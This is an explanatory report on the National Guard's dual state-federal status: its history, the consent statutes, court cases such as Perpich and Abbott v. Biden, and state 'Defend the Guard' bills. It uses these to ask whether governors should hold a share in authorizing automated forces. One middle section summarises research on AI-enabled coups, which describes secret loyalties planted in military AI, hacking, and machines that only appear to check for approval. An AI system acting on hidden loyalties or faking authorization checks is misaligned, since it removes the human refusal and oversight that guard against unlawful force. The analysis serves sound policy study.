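# National Guard Dual Status as a Model for Giving State Governors a Share in Military Command

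## What is the National Guard's dual status, and why does it matter for automated forces?

The US states maintain the National Guard, a part-time military force that is also a reserve for the US Army and Air Force. A state's governor commands its Guard members most of the time, but the president commands them once he orders them into federal service. This arrangement, called dual status, makes the Guard the only large American force that elected officials other than the president command. It may therefore be a reasonable starting point for deciding who should have to agree before armed machines act inside the country.

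A sergeant in the Kansas Guard might spend Monday stacking sandbags beside a river because the governor called out her unit. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *National Guard Mobilization* (2026), the governor holds supreme command of the state's forces until the United States takes them into its service. If a federal order does that on Tuesday, the president becomes her commander, the federal government pays her instead of the state, and federal military law and regulations replace the state's. As a rule, she can also no longer help the police make arrests, which she could have done on Monday if Kansas law allowed it.

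This transfer is called federalization, and it doesn't always require the governor's consent. In January 2026, Vermont legislators wanted to know by what authority the federal government had taken their state's 158th Fighter Wing. Gregory Knight explained on behalf of the Vermont Guard in *Joint Session Testimony* (2026) that the president had used a statute that lets him mobilize reserve forces for up to 24 months during a declared national emergency, without asking the governor. The emergency, declared on January 20, 2025, concerned drug trafficking. Most of the Guard's deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan relied on the same statute.

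### The three statuses

Guard members serve in one of three legal statuses, two of which are named after the titles of the US Code that govern them.

| | State active duty | Title 32 status | Title 10 status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Governor | Governor | President |
| Who pays | State | Federal government | Federal government |
| Whose rules apply | The state's | Federal regulations, under state command | Federal |
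| Typical tasks | Floods, wildfires and other missions the state defines | Drill weekends, large disaster responses, missions the president requests | Combat, overseas exercises, federal missions at home |
| Does the federal ban on military policing apply? | No | No | Yes |

Under the first two, the governor works through an adjutant general, the senior officer of the state's Guard, whom the governor appoints in most states. State active duty is the simplest case, and Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* cites the responses to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires as examples.

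Title 32 status combines federal funding and regulations with state command, according to the National Guard Association of the United States (NGAUS). It covers monthly drill weekends as well as missions that a president requests and a governor agrees to carry out, which can take Guard members well outside their own state. Because the governor keeps command, a president who wants troops in this status needs a governor willing to supply them.

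Knight told the Vermont legislators that even this three-way scheme is "a vast oversimplification." The three statuses have nearly 30 variants, and he hands out a sheet he calls the placemat to keep them straight. He wants Congress to simplify the system. Anyone who proposes to copy it for machines should probably consider that the people who run it need a reference sheet to keep track of it.

The District of Columbia sits outside the pattern. It has no governor, and the president commands its Guard at all times.

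### From militia to federal reserve

The Constitution does not mention the National Guard, but two clauses in Article I's list of Congress's powers deal with the militia, the body of citizens whom a government can call to arms. The first lets Congress provide for calling out the militia "to execute the Laws of the Union, suppress Insurrections and repel Invasions." The second lets Congress organize, arm and discipline the militia, and govern whatever part of it is in federal service. It leaves the states to choose the officers and train the militia, but the training must follow rules set by Congress.

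Neither clause lets a governor veto a call-up for one of the three purposes. People who treat the Guard as a constitutional check on the president tend to assume the text gives the states more power than it does.

In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court ruling on whether governors can veto training missions abroad, Justice John Paul Stevens traced the history of the Constitution's army and militia clauses. Many of the founders thought a standing national army would threaten both personal liberty and the states. Edmund Randolph told Virginia's ratifying convention that every member of the federal convention had felt indignation at the idea. Others had seen the militia fight in the Revolution and did not want to depend on it again. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist* that faith in the militia had nearly lost the country its independence. The compromise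 gave Congress power over both an army and a militia.

For a century Congress did little with the militia. Its 1792 statute required able-bodied male citizens between 18 and 45 to enroll and to report with their own musket, bayonet and at least 24 cartridges. Hardly anyone complied, and the militia remained an unreliable fighting force throughout the period. Theodore Roosevelt called the militia law "obsolete and worthless" in 1901, the year Congress repealed the statute.

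The Dick Act of 1903 began reforming the militia by splitting it into an organized part, the National Guard of the several states, and a reserve made up of everyone else. It gave the Guard federal money, Regular Army instructors, and the Regular Army's table of organization. Congress expected this force to serve only on American soil, but in 1908 it amended the act to allow service abroad. When the Army planned to send Guard units into Mexico, Attorney General George Wickersham objected. He reasoned in 1912 that the Constitution lists three purposes for calling out the militia, and that none of them permits sending it into a foreign country to execute American laws that have no force there.

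Congress got around the limit on where Guard members could serve by changing their legal status. Under the National Defense Act of 1916, every member took a dual oath to the nation and the state, promising to obey both the president and the governor. The president could now draft members out of the militia and into the Army, where the three constitutional purposes for calling up the militia no longer restricted them. This worked in the First World War but nearly destroyed the Guard, because the draft ended each man's militia membership and Congress had not provided for restoring it when he came home.

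The 1933 amendments fixed this by creating today's dual status. Since then, everyone who enlists in a state's Guard has simultaneously enlisted in the National Guard of the United States, a federal reserve. The federal membership is inactive until the soldier is ordered to federal active duty. She is relieved of duty in the state Guard from the date of that order and returns to it when the federal duty ends. Congress also directed the Army to keep Guard units intact where practicable, so that the state gets back a working company rather than individual soldiers.

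Stevens compared the result to three hats in a closet, one civilian, one for the state militia and one for the Army, of which the Guard member wears only one at a time. The governor and the president likewise take turns in command. Under ordinary dual status, they never both have to approve the same order to the same federalized soldier. A scheme that required both to approve would be new, even if it resembled dual status.

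Funding, like the law, favors federal control of the Guard. By 1990, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, the federal government supplied virtually all of the Guard's funding and equipment. A state that wants troops entirely its own can raise a separate state defense force at its own expense. Knight told Vermont's legislators that the federal government cannot take these forces into its service, but the Court left that question open. Stevens noted that older statutes for calling out the militia might still apply to them.

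### How much of the US military this is

The Guard is large. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a brief on reserve forces, lists the strength Congress enacted for fiscal year 2026 as 328,000 for the Army National Guard and 106,300 for the Air National Guard, or 434,300 together. For 2027 the administration requested 331,300 and 107,400. By August 2026 the House had passed a bill with those numbers, and a Senate committee had included them in its own bill.

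The Guard's share of the force depends on which total it is measured against. The companion brief on full-time forces, also titled *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), lists 454,000 people in the active Army and 321,500 in the active Air Force. When the purely federal reserves of both services are also counted, the Guard makes up about 34 percent of the Army's people, 21 percent of the Air Force's, and 30 percent of the two combined. NGAUS gives higher figures, 40 percent of the Army's "operational force" and 30 percent of the Air Force's, but it seems to be using a narrower base than total headcount. The Guard is about a fifth of all the armed services combined. In *2027 Posture Statement*, Nordhaus (2026), the general who heads the National Guard Bureau, told senators that the Guard provides that fifth for 4 percent of the defense budget.

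So in ordinary times governors command about a third of the Army's people. Each governor commands only a small part of that force, but the parts have serious military capability. In 2025 a bomb wing of the Missouri Air Guard prepared with its active-duty counterpart for the largest B-2 strike the United States has ever flown. In the same year, Nordhaus reported, more than 3,800 service members in 19 states reinforced law enforcement.

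### Why the ban on military policing skips most of the Guard

That last figure would cause concern if those people had been regular soldiers, because the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the federal armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it. A posse comitatus is a group of citizens a sheriff summons to help keep order, and the act stops officials from summoning soldiers instead.

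The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained* recounts that Congress passed the law in 1878, after Reconstruction, to keep the federal army from interfering while white supremacists built Jim Crow in the South. The law's principle now serves a broader purpose, and the center, a law institute that campaigns for tighter limits on domestic deployment, treats it as an extension of constitutional safeguards that go back to abuses by the British army.

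The Posse Comitatus Act binds the Guard only in Title 10 status because of the dual enlistment. The act covers the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Space Force. A Guard member on state active duty or in Title 32 status belongs, for legal purposes, to a state militia, which the act does not cover. A federal order makes her part of the Army, and the act then applies until she returns to state status. *Notes on Posse Comitatus Act* (Zdatny, 2026) gave Vermont's legislators the same reading, that the limit covers federal personnel but not the Guard under the governor's command.

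This makes the governor's command matter more in practice than the militia clauses alone would suggest. A president who wants Guard members to make arrests can ask a governor to provide them under Title 32, but the governor has to agree. The president can instead federalize them without the governor's consent, but they then generally lose the power to police.

The Posse Comitatus Act's limits on using federal troops to enforce the law have wide exceptions. The Brennan Center counts 26 statutes that expressly authorize the military to execute the law in some circumstances. Most are obscure, such as one about guano islands. The most important is the Insurrection Act, a set of statutes that lets the president use troops at home against insurrection or obstruction of the law, in some circumstances without a request from the state and against its wishes. The Department of Defense also claims that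 commanders may act on their own against sudden large disturbances when they cannot reach the president, but no court has tested this claim. In the District of Columbia, the Justice Department has long maintained that the DC Guard can serve as militia, and so fall outside the Posse Comitatus Act, while the president commands it. If that is right, the District is the one place where the president can use the Guard as police without a governor's agreement.

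The act is also weak in practice. People whom soldiers have unlawfully policed cannot sue for damages under it, and courts do not have to exclude evidence that soldiers gathered in violation of it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to change both. For now, compliance depends largely on officers and soldiers knowing the rule and refusing to break it.

### Why automation raises the question

Everything described so far assumes that the forces are made up of people. The Kansas sergeant swore an oath to both governments and belongs to two organizations that transfer her between them. An officer who orders her to break the law can't be sure she will obey. Automated forces are armed systems that can carry out orders without soldiers who might refuse them, so an officer commanding them would not have that doubt.

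Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that even dictators need other people. A leader who wants to seize power with the army has to persuade soldiers to go along, and in mature democracies soldiers mostly stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. They therefore see reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. If machines that obey one person replace the soldiers, that person no longer has to persuade anybody.

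The three authors give plausible reasons why an army might buy such machines. The head of state is usually the lawful commander in chief, so requiring the machines to obey him sounds like ordinary procedure. Engineers might train a system to follow both the law and the president without making clear which takes priority when they conflict. Fear of war could lead an army to deploy systems before they are fully tested. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole military, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

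The argument's main limit, which the report acknowledges, is that it concerns systems well beyond anything that existed in April 2025. These systems would outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and could replace soldiers outright. Human refusal also has a patchy record. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by human soldiers. Still, refusal sometimes works, and a force that cannot refuse would remove that chance.

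In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and several commanders did not carry out the orders they received. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says those refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. It adds that better engineering of AI would not remove the risk of such orders being obeyed, because a machine that does exactly what its commander intends would help carry out a coup if the commander intended one.

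One could try to restore the refusal in two places. The first is the military system itself, which developers could train to obey the law and reject unlawful orders, as Forethought's 2025 paper recommends. The paper acknowledges that officers may not trust software to overrule them on a legal question, that the law is often unclear in the crises where it matters most, and that a leader with good AI advice could craft a justification that the system accepts.

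The other place is in the chain of people who give the order. The authors propose that no single individual should be able to control enough military AI to stage a coup, and they suggest two ways to ensure this. Different groups of weapons could report to different officers, so that a general can move a large force only by going through human subordinates, much as now. Or a large group of weapons could act as one body but accept an order only after several people have approved it, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, they consider barring autonomous weapons from ever firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with a domestic insurrection. This would be stricter than the Posse Comitatus Act, because the Insurrection Act makes an exception that allows troops to be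 used in an insurrection.

The 2026 list turns these ideas into an agenda for Congress. The author notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the department could rescind it at any time. The list calls for firmer rules that would make such weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. Possible rules include a cap on how much autonomous force one human can command, multi-party authorization, and geofencing, which builds in limits on where a machine will operate. The author concedes that some of these rules could slow the adoption of useful systems and that a democracy also has to survive its foreign competitors. One side of the dispute over governors raises the same concerns.

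The 2025 report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: a command structure that gives one person too much power, secret loyalties that a developer builds into the software, hacking, and the secret building of a new force. Shared approval addresses the first, but it does little about a machine that only appears to check for approval.

### From several officials to governors

Neither Forethought text proposes giving governors a part in authorization. The 2025 report refers to "multiple high-ranking officials," and the 2026 list does not say who the several parties should be. Including governors is an inference, based on a weakness in the original idea. High-ranking officials in the executive branch mostly serve at the president's pleasure, so a requirement that several of them approve an order may not hold for long against a determined president, who could quickly replace them.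 The president cannot dismiss a governor, who is elected by state voters. The country already trusts governors with tanks and fighter aircraft through the Guard, and has for a long time.

Under such a scheme, a governor would hold a command share, which is one part of a divided authorization and is useless by itself. The machines would treat an order as valid only when enough shares were combined, and the number required is called the threshold. This is like a bank vault with several keyholders, any three of whom can open it. Two keyholders can't open it together, and one who is asleep or corrupt can't open it alone or stop three others from opening it.

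The vault also shows how a governor's share could give her very little power. If any three keyholders can open it, and the president can count on three who are not governors, he doesn't need the key held by the governor of the state where the machines are being sent. To give her a real say, the designers would have to set the threshold high enough that the others cannot reach it without her, or require her key for any order to act in her state. The second rule would let her stop a president from using the machines there unlawfully, but also from using them to enforce a court order she dislikes.

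## When does a governor's consent bind the president?

Federal law lets a governor refuse the president in some ordinary situations, but almost never in an emergency, when a president would be most likely to use force at home. She can decline a request for troops who would stay under her command, and she can block short training tours inside the country. But if the president declares a national emergency, or decides that a rebellion is obstructing federal law, he can call her Guard members into federal service without her consent.

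The rules on consent are spread across several statutes because Guard members belong to two organizations. Some statutes allow them to be activated as federal reservists, and others allow them to be called out as state militia. Two provisions of Title 32 cover missions and units that remain under the governor's control.

| Statute | What it allows | Can the governor refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 12301(a) | Mobilization in a war or emergency that Congress has declared | No |
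| 10 U.S.C. 12301(b) | Up to 15 days of active duty a year | Yes inside the US; abroad, only on narrow grounds |
| 10 U.S.C. 12301(d) | Active duty for members who volunteer | Yes inside the US; abroad, only on narrow grounds |
| 10 U.S.C. 12301(f) | Limits refusals of overseas duty under (b) and (d) | Not applicable |
| 10 U.S.C. 12302 | Up to 24 months in an emergency that the president has declared | No |
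| 10 U.S.C. 12304 | Up to 365 days for a named operation or after certain attacks | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 12406 | Guard call-up against invasion or rebellion, or to execute federal law | No express right, though orders go through her |
| 10 U.S.C. 251 | Troops against an insurrection aimed at a state's government | The state has to ask first |
| 10 U.S.C. 252 | Troops against rebellion or obstruction of federal law | No |
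| 10 U.S.C. 253 | Troops to protect constitutional rights or federal law | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 254 and 255 | A proclamation to disperse; coverage of Guam and the Virgin Islands | No |
| 32 U.S.C. 502(f) | Federally funded duty under state command | Yes |
| 32 U.S.C. 104(c) | Changes to a unit's branch, organization or allotment | Yes, unless Congress sets the rule aside |

### Call-ups of federal reservists

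Section 12301(a), part of the U.S. Code's *Reserve components generally* provision, grants the broadest power. In a war or an emergency that Congress has declared, the military can order any reserve unit to active duty until six months after the war or emergency ends. Neither the governor nor the soldiers can refuse. Congress last declared war in 1942, so presidents have mostly used two other statutes that they can invoke on their own.

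Section 12302, under which the federal government mobilized Vermont's fighter wing, requires only that the president declare a national emergency, and it lets him keep up to a million reservists on duty at once. Section 12304 covers up to 200,000 reservists for a named military operation, or for the response to a terrorist attack or a weapon of mass destruction. Congress barred presidents from using section 12304 for functions authorized by the Insurrection Act or section 12406, so a president who wants to put down unrest needs another source of authority. Section 12302 has no such bar, although the Posse Comitatus Act would still limit what those troops could do.

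Since 1952, the governor has had to consent before Guard members can be ordered to duty under what are now subsections (b) and (d) of section 12301. Subsection (b) lets the military order reservists to duty involuntarily for up to 15 days a year, and subsection (d) covers volunteers. Subsection (f), which Congress added in 1986, rules out most of the governor's reasons for refusing when the duty is abroad.

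Subsection (f) does not mention duty inside the United States, so a governor can still refuse, for any reason, to send volunteers on a domestic mission under subsection (d). This is the governor's widest veto over Title 10 service, but the president can bypass it by declaring an emergency and ordering the same people to go under section 12302.

### Call-ups of the militia

Section 12406 lets the president call Guard units into federal service if there is a foreign invasion or a rebellion against federal authority, or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. He decides how many troops he needs, but his orders must go "through the governors." That phrase could mean that a governor has to cooperate, or only that her office passes the order on. In 1990, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it from an earlier version of the statute without explaining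 what it required, and it came before the courts in the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

Only one of the Insurrection Act's five sections, section 251, gives the state a real choice. If there is an insurrection against a state's government, the president may send troops, including the militia of other states, when the legislature asks for them. The governor may ask only if the legislature cannot meet. This rule follows Article IV of the Constitution, which guarantees the states protection against "domestic Violence" on the same condition. It probably has the strongest constitutional basis of any consent rule.

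Sections 252 and 253 let the president act without a state's request. Under section 252, he can use the militia of any state and the regular armed forces when he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The section sets no time limit.

Section 253 covers violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights when the state cannot or will not protect them. It also covers violence that obstructs federal law. The provision goes back to an 1871 law against the Ku Klux Klan. Requiring the governor's consent would have defeated its purpose, since the governor might be the one refusing to protect people. Any proposal to give governors a veto over the domestic use of force needs a rule for that case.

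Section 254 requires the president, before he uses troops, to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home. Section 255 counts Guam and the Virgin Islands as states under the act.

### Missions and units that stay with the state

Section 502(f) of Title 32 lets Guard members do training or other duty beyond their regular drills, including missions that the president or the secretary of defense requests. The governor can refuse these requests because they are not orders.

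Under the *Active Guard and Reserve duty* provision in Title 32 of the U.S. Code, a governor may order a Guard member to full-time duty under section 502(f) only if the secretary of the Army or Air Force consents. The rule mainly covers the staff who recruit, train and run the Guard, so it governs personnel rather than the use of force. Apart from the dual-status commanders whom a president and a governor appoint together, this is one of the few cases in which the state and federal governments must both approve the same person's duty.

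The governor who sends the troops must consent to a Title 32 mission. A governor who objects to receiving another state's Guard has to rely on other law, and some states have passed their own. *Governor Bob Ferguson signs bill restricting armed forces from entering Washington*, from the Washington Governor's Office, describes a 2025 law that requires the governor's permission before another state's Guard can enter. Idaho, Montana and Texas have similar laws. Washington's law exempts troops the president has mobilized, presumably because a state could not keep them out anyway.

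Section 104(c) requires the governor's approval for any change to the "branch, organization, or allotment" of a unit located entirely within one state. A related statute, 10 U.S.C. 18238, protects units from relocation or withdrawal. As long as Congress keeps both rules in place, the Pentagon cannot respond to a governor's resistance by dissolving her units or moving them to a state with a more cooperative governor.

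### Perpich v. Department of Defense

The leading case on whether governors have any constitutional right to refuse consent began with training missions in Honduras. Before 1952, the federal government could order Guard units to active duty only in a national emergency. That year Congress replaced the emergency requirement for active duty and training with a requirement that the governor consent. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, governors seem to have consented routinely for the next 33 years.

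In 1985 the governor of California refused to let 450 Guard members train in Honduras, which bordered three countries with civil wars. Maine's governor soon refused a similar mission. The Pentagon had reason to worry, because by then the Guard supplied 46 percent of the Army's combat units. A governor who disliked American policy in Central America could interfere with how a large part of the Army prepared for war.

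Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which is now section 12301(f). Under it, a governor may not withhold consent to duty abroad because of any objection to its "location, purpose, type, or schedule," which covers nearly everything a governor might dislike about a mission.

Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued after the amendment kept him from blocking a January 1987 training mission to Central America. The district judge ruled against him, reasoning that Congress had created the veto as an accommodation to the states and could therefore take it back.

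A divided panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, disagreed, reading the Constitution as leaving the training of the Guard to the states unless Congress found an exigency or extraordinary need for federal control. The full court then threw out the panel's decision and sided with the federal government, with two judges dissenting. Massachusetts had already lost a parallel challenge in the First Circuit in October 1988, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*.

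The states were divided over Perpich's case. Five attorneys general supported him at the Supreme Court, while those of 22 states argued for the federal government, as did NGAUS, the Guard's association. Many states evidently thought a Guard the Army could rely on mattered more to them than a veto.

The Court ruled against Perpich unanimously in June 1990. Justice Stevens began with Minnesota's concession that dual enlistment is valid. A soldier who trains under a federal order is therefore outside the state militia at the time, and the Army is training its own soldier. The Constitution's reservation of training to the states covers only the militia, so it does not apply to that soldier.

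Perpich also relied on the Constitution's three purposes for calling out the militia, none of which covers a peacetime exercise in Honduras. Stevens was willing to assume that the three purposes limit what Congress can do with Guard members who stay in the militia. But Congress has a separate power to raise and support armies, and the Court had held in 1918 that the militia clauses do not restrict it. The Guard members who fought in France in the First World War were not serving any of the three purposes either. Stevens read the militia clauses as adding to Congress's powers without limiting its power over the Army.

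Minnesota replied that this would make the states' authority to train their militia meaningless in practice. Stevens answered that Minnesota had about 13,000 Guard members and the Army took at most a few hundred at a time, for short periods. The state could still train the rest and use them in emergencies, and it could raise a defense force of its own. This answer works well for training trips but would be weaker if the Army took most of a state's Guard for a year. The reasoning about the Army power, however, does not depend on how many soldiers the Army takes.

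The Court held that the Constitution had never required the veto that Congress gave governors in 1952, so Congress could repeal part of it. The Court said it was not its role to decide whether either law was wise.

Both sides agreed that a governor may still refuse overseas duty if sending the troops would interfere with the state's ability to handle a local emergency. The Court thought she might also refuse an order so intrusive that the state could no longer train its forces for local service. Perpich argued that the emergency exception was nearly useless because governors cannot predict floods, and no governor could persuade the Army that she needed a few hundred particular soldiers when thousands remained at home. He was probably right about small missions, but the exception could matter if the Army wanted a state's only engineer battalion during a flood.

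### Guard members whom the president has not called up

*Perpich* settled what happens after a federal order, but not how far the president can control Guard members who are still working for the governor. A dispute over COVID-19 vaccines brought that question to court.

In August 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the whole military to take the COVID-19 vaccine, including Guard members in state status. The next day Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered that no government body in the state could compel anyone to take it, and he later applied this order to the Texas Guard. The Pentagon threatened to court-martial or discharge members who refused, bar them from drills and withhold their pay. It also threatened to withhold money from the states. Abbott sued over the measures against Guard members but did not contest the threat to withhold money from the states.

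The district judge denied Abbott a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the government was mostly setting conditions on its own money, which Congress had authorized it to do. In June 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated that decision. By then Congress had ended the vaccine mandate, but more than 1,000 Texas Guard members had neither taken the shot nor asked for an exemption, and the Pentagon had kept the option of punishing them.

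Judge Andrew Oldham (2023) based the court's opinion in *Abbott v. Biden* on the verbs of the militia clause. Congress may provide for "organizing, arming, and disciplining" the militia at any time, but for "governing" only the part in federal service. In the eighteenth century, "discipline" could mean either instruction or punishment. Oldham chose instruction because the clause has the states train the militia "according to the discipline prescribed by Congress," and it makes little sense to train people according to punishments. Governing soldiers included commanding and punishing them. The president could therefore set a vaccine requirement for the Texas Guard, but only Texas could punish members who ignored it, unless the president first called them into federal service.

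The ruling has less weight than its language suggests. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the constitutional reasoning. The court sent the case back without blocking anything. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the Speaker of the House that it disagreed with the decision and would challenge it in future, but saw no reason to go to the Supreme Court over a mandate that no longer existed. The two sides then agreed to drop the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abbott v. Biden*, the judge dismissed it without prejudice in January 2024, which means Texas could sue again.

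The department's main argument on the merits was that every Guard member has also enlisted in the federal reserve, so the military can discharge a reservist who does not meet its standards even if the president has never called her up. This argument relies on the dual enlistment that decided *Perpich*. It seems strong as a defense of discharge from the federal reserve, but weaker as a justification for court-martialing someone who was serving the state at the time.

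*Abbott* would protect governors less if their forces were automated. A governor's exclusive power to punish matters because people respond to the threat of punishment, whereas machines would be controlled by their software and by whoever holds the credentials. Congress can organize and arm the militia even when it is in state hands. A court might well treat the software in an armed drone as part of the militia's arms, and Congress could then decide what a state's machines will do without federalizing them.

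### The Space Force transfer

In 2024 the Air Force asked Congress to set aside the rule that governors must approve changes to their units. The Space Force, created in 2019, had taken over the regular services' space missions, but Air National Guard units still operated missile-warning, satellite and electronic-warfare systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Transfer of Space Aligned National Guard Units* (2024) describes the proposal, which would have waived sections 104(c) and 18238. It concerned nine units with 578 positions in Alaska, California, Colorado, Florida, Hawaii and Ohio.

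The Air Force estimated that the change would take less than 3 percent of any state's Air Guard positions. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall assured governors that it would happen only once and set no precedent. The governors of all 50 states and five territories opposed it anyway, as did the National Guard Bureau. The National Governors Association's *Governors Stand Firm on Preserving National Guard Authority* called governors "co-equal partners in the American system of government" and demanded that the military follow the approval rule.

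According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guardsmen to Guardians*, the House wanted to require the affected governors' approval for the transfer, but the Senate preferred the Space Force's plan and prevailed. The defense act that became law in December 2024 authorized the transfer without the governors' consent. By August 2025, senators had retreated from an attempt to stop it, according to *Air Guard Transfers to Space Force Appear Likely as Senators Backtrack* (2025). One amendment would have required the Air Force to hold "sustained consultation" with the governors and report to Congress before the transfer.

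Congress removed the requirement for governors' consent to the transfers, but the governors' side won some protections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Will Begin Assuming National Guard Missions in October*, the Space Force had to keep the units in their states for ten years and, as far as practicable, avoid relocating any individual for three. It also still needed the consent of each Guard member it transferred.

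Guard members' consent had a visible effect. In an earlier survey by Guard officials, 70 percent of respondents said they would rather retrain or retire than join the Space Force. The Space Force took over the nine missions on October 1, 2025, and George (2025) reported in *Space Force Enhances Lethality, Streamlines Operations with ANG Mission Transfer* that 105 Guard members had applied for its full-time jobs. In Colorado, the Guard had to find new work for those who stayed. *Hickenlooper Applauds Remissioning of Hundreds of Colorado Airmen* (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026) announced the reassignment of 393 of them in May 2026. If the units had consisted of machines, no one else's consent would have mattered once the governors' approval was no longer required.

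### Defend the Guard

Some state legislators have tried to regain a veto through state law. Their "Defend the Guard" bills would bar a state from releasing its Guard for active-duty combat unless Congress has declared war or formally called out the militia. Legislators from both parties have introduced versions in more than ten states.

The constitutional case for the bills concerns Congress as much as the governors. The text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB104 (2026) Detail* (2026) argues that the Constitution gives Congress the exclusive power to declare war and that Congress has abdicated it to the executive. The Wyoming Legislature's *Defend the guard act* (2025) opens with similar findings. Supporters hope that a president who cannot count on the Guard would have to ask Congress for a vote before starting a war.

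The war with Iran has made this complaint current. In September 2026, seven months into the conflict, *More Fighters Deploy to Middle East Amid Readiness Concerns* (Gordon, 2026) reported that a fresh Guard squadron of F-16s was rotating into the region. Two weeks earlier, 27 Vermont veterans and relatives of Guard members had published a letter supporting a Defend the Guard bill (*Vermont veterans, Guard families seek support for Defend the Guard Act*, VTDigger, 2026). On November 19, Senate Republicans again blocked a resolution to end the war unless Congress authorized it, as News From The States (2026) reported in *US Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. Both chambers had passed a similar measure earlier in the year.

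Some of these bills have passed one chamber, but as of late 2025 no state had enacted one. The Idaho Senate passed its version 27 to 8 in March 2024, according to the Idaho Legislature's *S1252* (2024). In January 2026 the New Hampshire House voted 182 to 159 against killing its bill and then passed it. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB104-FN* (2025) shows that a Senate committee opposed the bill 8 to 0 soon afterward, and the full Senate shelved it on March 5. NH Cornerstone's *HB104* (2026) counts 53 submissions in favor and two against, so public opinion was not obviously the obstacle, though people who write to a legislature about such a bill are rarely a cross-section of the state.

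States have no legal right to withhold Guard members as the bills direct, because sections 12301(a), 12302 and 12304 let the federal government order its own reservists to duty without a governor's release. A state law blocking such an order would conflict with federal law, and after *Perpich* courts would almost certainly strike it down. The bills might have some effect on volunteers under section 12301(d), which still requires the governor's consent, but the Montgomery Amendment rules out most objections to duty abroad.

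The other difficulty is that the federal government pays for nearly all of the Guard and claims the power to cut off funding to a state that does not follow its rules. This is the one threat Abbott left unchallenged. In Idaho, a general warned that the bill endangered the Guard's resources, and the sponsor replied that an Idaho congressman with a senior seat on the Appropriations Committee would protect them. New Hampshire's bill, according to Ground News' *NH lawmakers pass new version of Defend the Guard Act* (2026), would have taken effect only after four other states adopted similar laws. That would make it harder for the Pentagon to punish one state as an example.

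These bills also do little to limit domestic use of the Guard. The Kentucky Legislature (2026) considered a version that lets the governor consent to Title 32 missions supporting civil authorities inside the country, and to border missions of up to 30 days when a governor has declared an invasion. A president who wanted Kentucky's Guard for police work in another state would still need only the consent of Kentucky's governor.

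### Consent that Congress can withdraw

Nearly all of the governor's rights of refusal come from Congress, which can easily take them back. Two refusals after 33 years of routine consent led Congress to narrow the right through the Montgomery Amendment. Congress also overrode it for the Space Force transfer, despite the governors' unanimous opposition. A statutory veto may last only if governors seldom use it to block something the military badly wants.

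The rights that come from the Constitution are harder to remove, but they would not help much with automated forces because they cover only the militia. The Constitution lets the states appoint militia officers and train the militia, and under *Abbott* they alone govern it until a federal call-up. Congress could put every armed machine in the regular Army, where governors have no role, and no court would stop it. Congress could give governors a share in commanding such a force, but only a constitutional amendment could make that share permanent.

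A right that Congress can repeal still offers some protection against a president acting alone, who could not have waived section 104(c) himself. The Air Force sent its proposal to Congress in March 2024 and did not take over the space missions until October 2025. A president who planned to use force unlawfully within a week could not wait for a bill to pass, and one without a majority in Congress might never get the bill passed.

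The exceptions could be a bigger weakness than the risk of repeal. Congress would be tempted to let the president act without a governor's share in a national emergency, since that is when delay is most dangerous. But under section 12302 the president declares the emergency himself. If the requirement for a governor's share had the same exception, he could bypass her consent by signing a declaration.

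## What happened when presidents and governors fought over the Guard before 2025?

Before 2025, a president who ordered the Guard into federal service got control of it, usually within a day. Governors resisted more successfully when a president only asked for troops, and during the War of 1812, before the U.S. Supreme Court had settled who decides whether an emergency exists. The record does not suggest that governors dependably protect liberty. In the best-known case, at Little Rock in 1957, a governor used his Guard to defy a federal court, and the president took control of the Guard from him.

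### The War of 1812

New England's Federalist leaders hated the war with Britain. Connecticut Explored's *War of 1812* recounts that Congress declared it in June 1812 without a single Federalist vote, and that President James Madison meant to use state militia to seize Canada. When Major General Henry Dearborn asked Connecticut for five companies, Governor Roger Griswold refused. Today in Connecticut History's *July 2* (2021) describes the standoff as close to a constitutional crisis.

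Massachusetts received similar requests. In *Governor Caleb Strong to Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts*, Strong asked on August 1 whether a governor could decide for himself if one of the Constitution's three reasons for calling out the militia had arisen. The three justices who were close enough to reply in time said that he could.

The justices reasoned that the Constitution lists three reasons for calling out the militia but does not say who decides when one has arisen. Powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states remain with the states, and Massachusetts had put its governor in command. If the president could decide, he could take the whole militia whenever he liked. The justices expected no harm from leaving the decision to governors, because an invasion is easy to recognize and a governor would want to respond to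 one.

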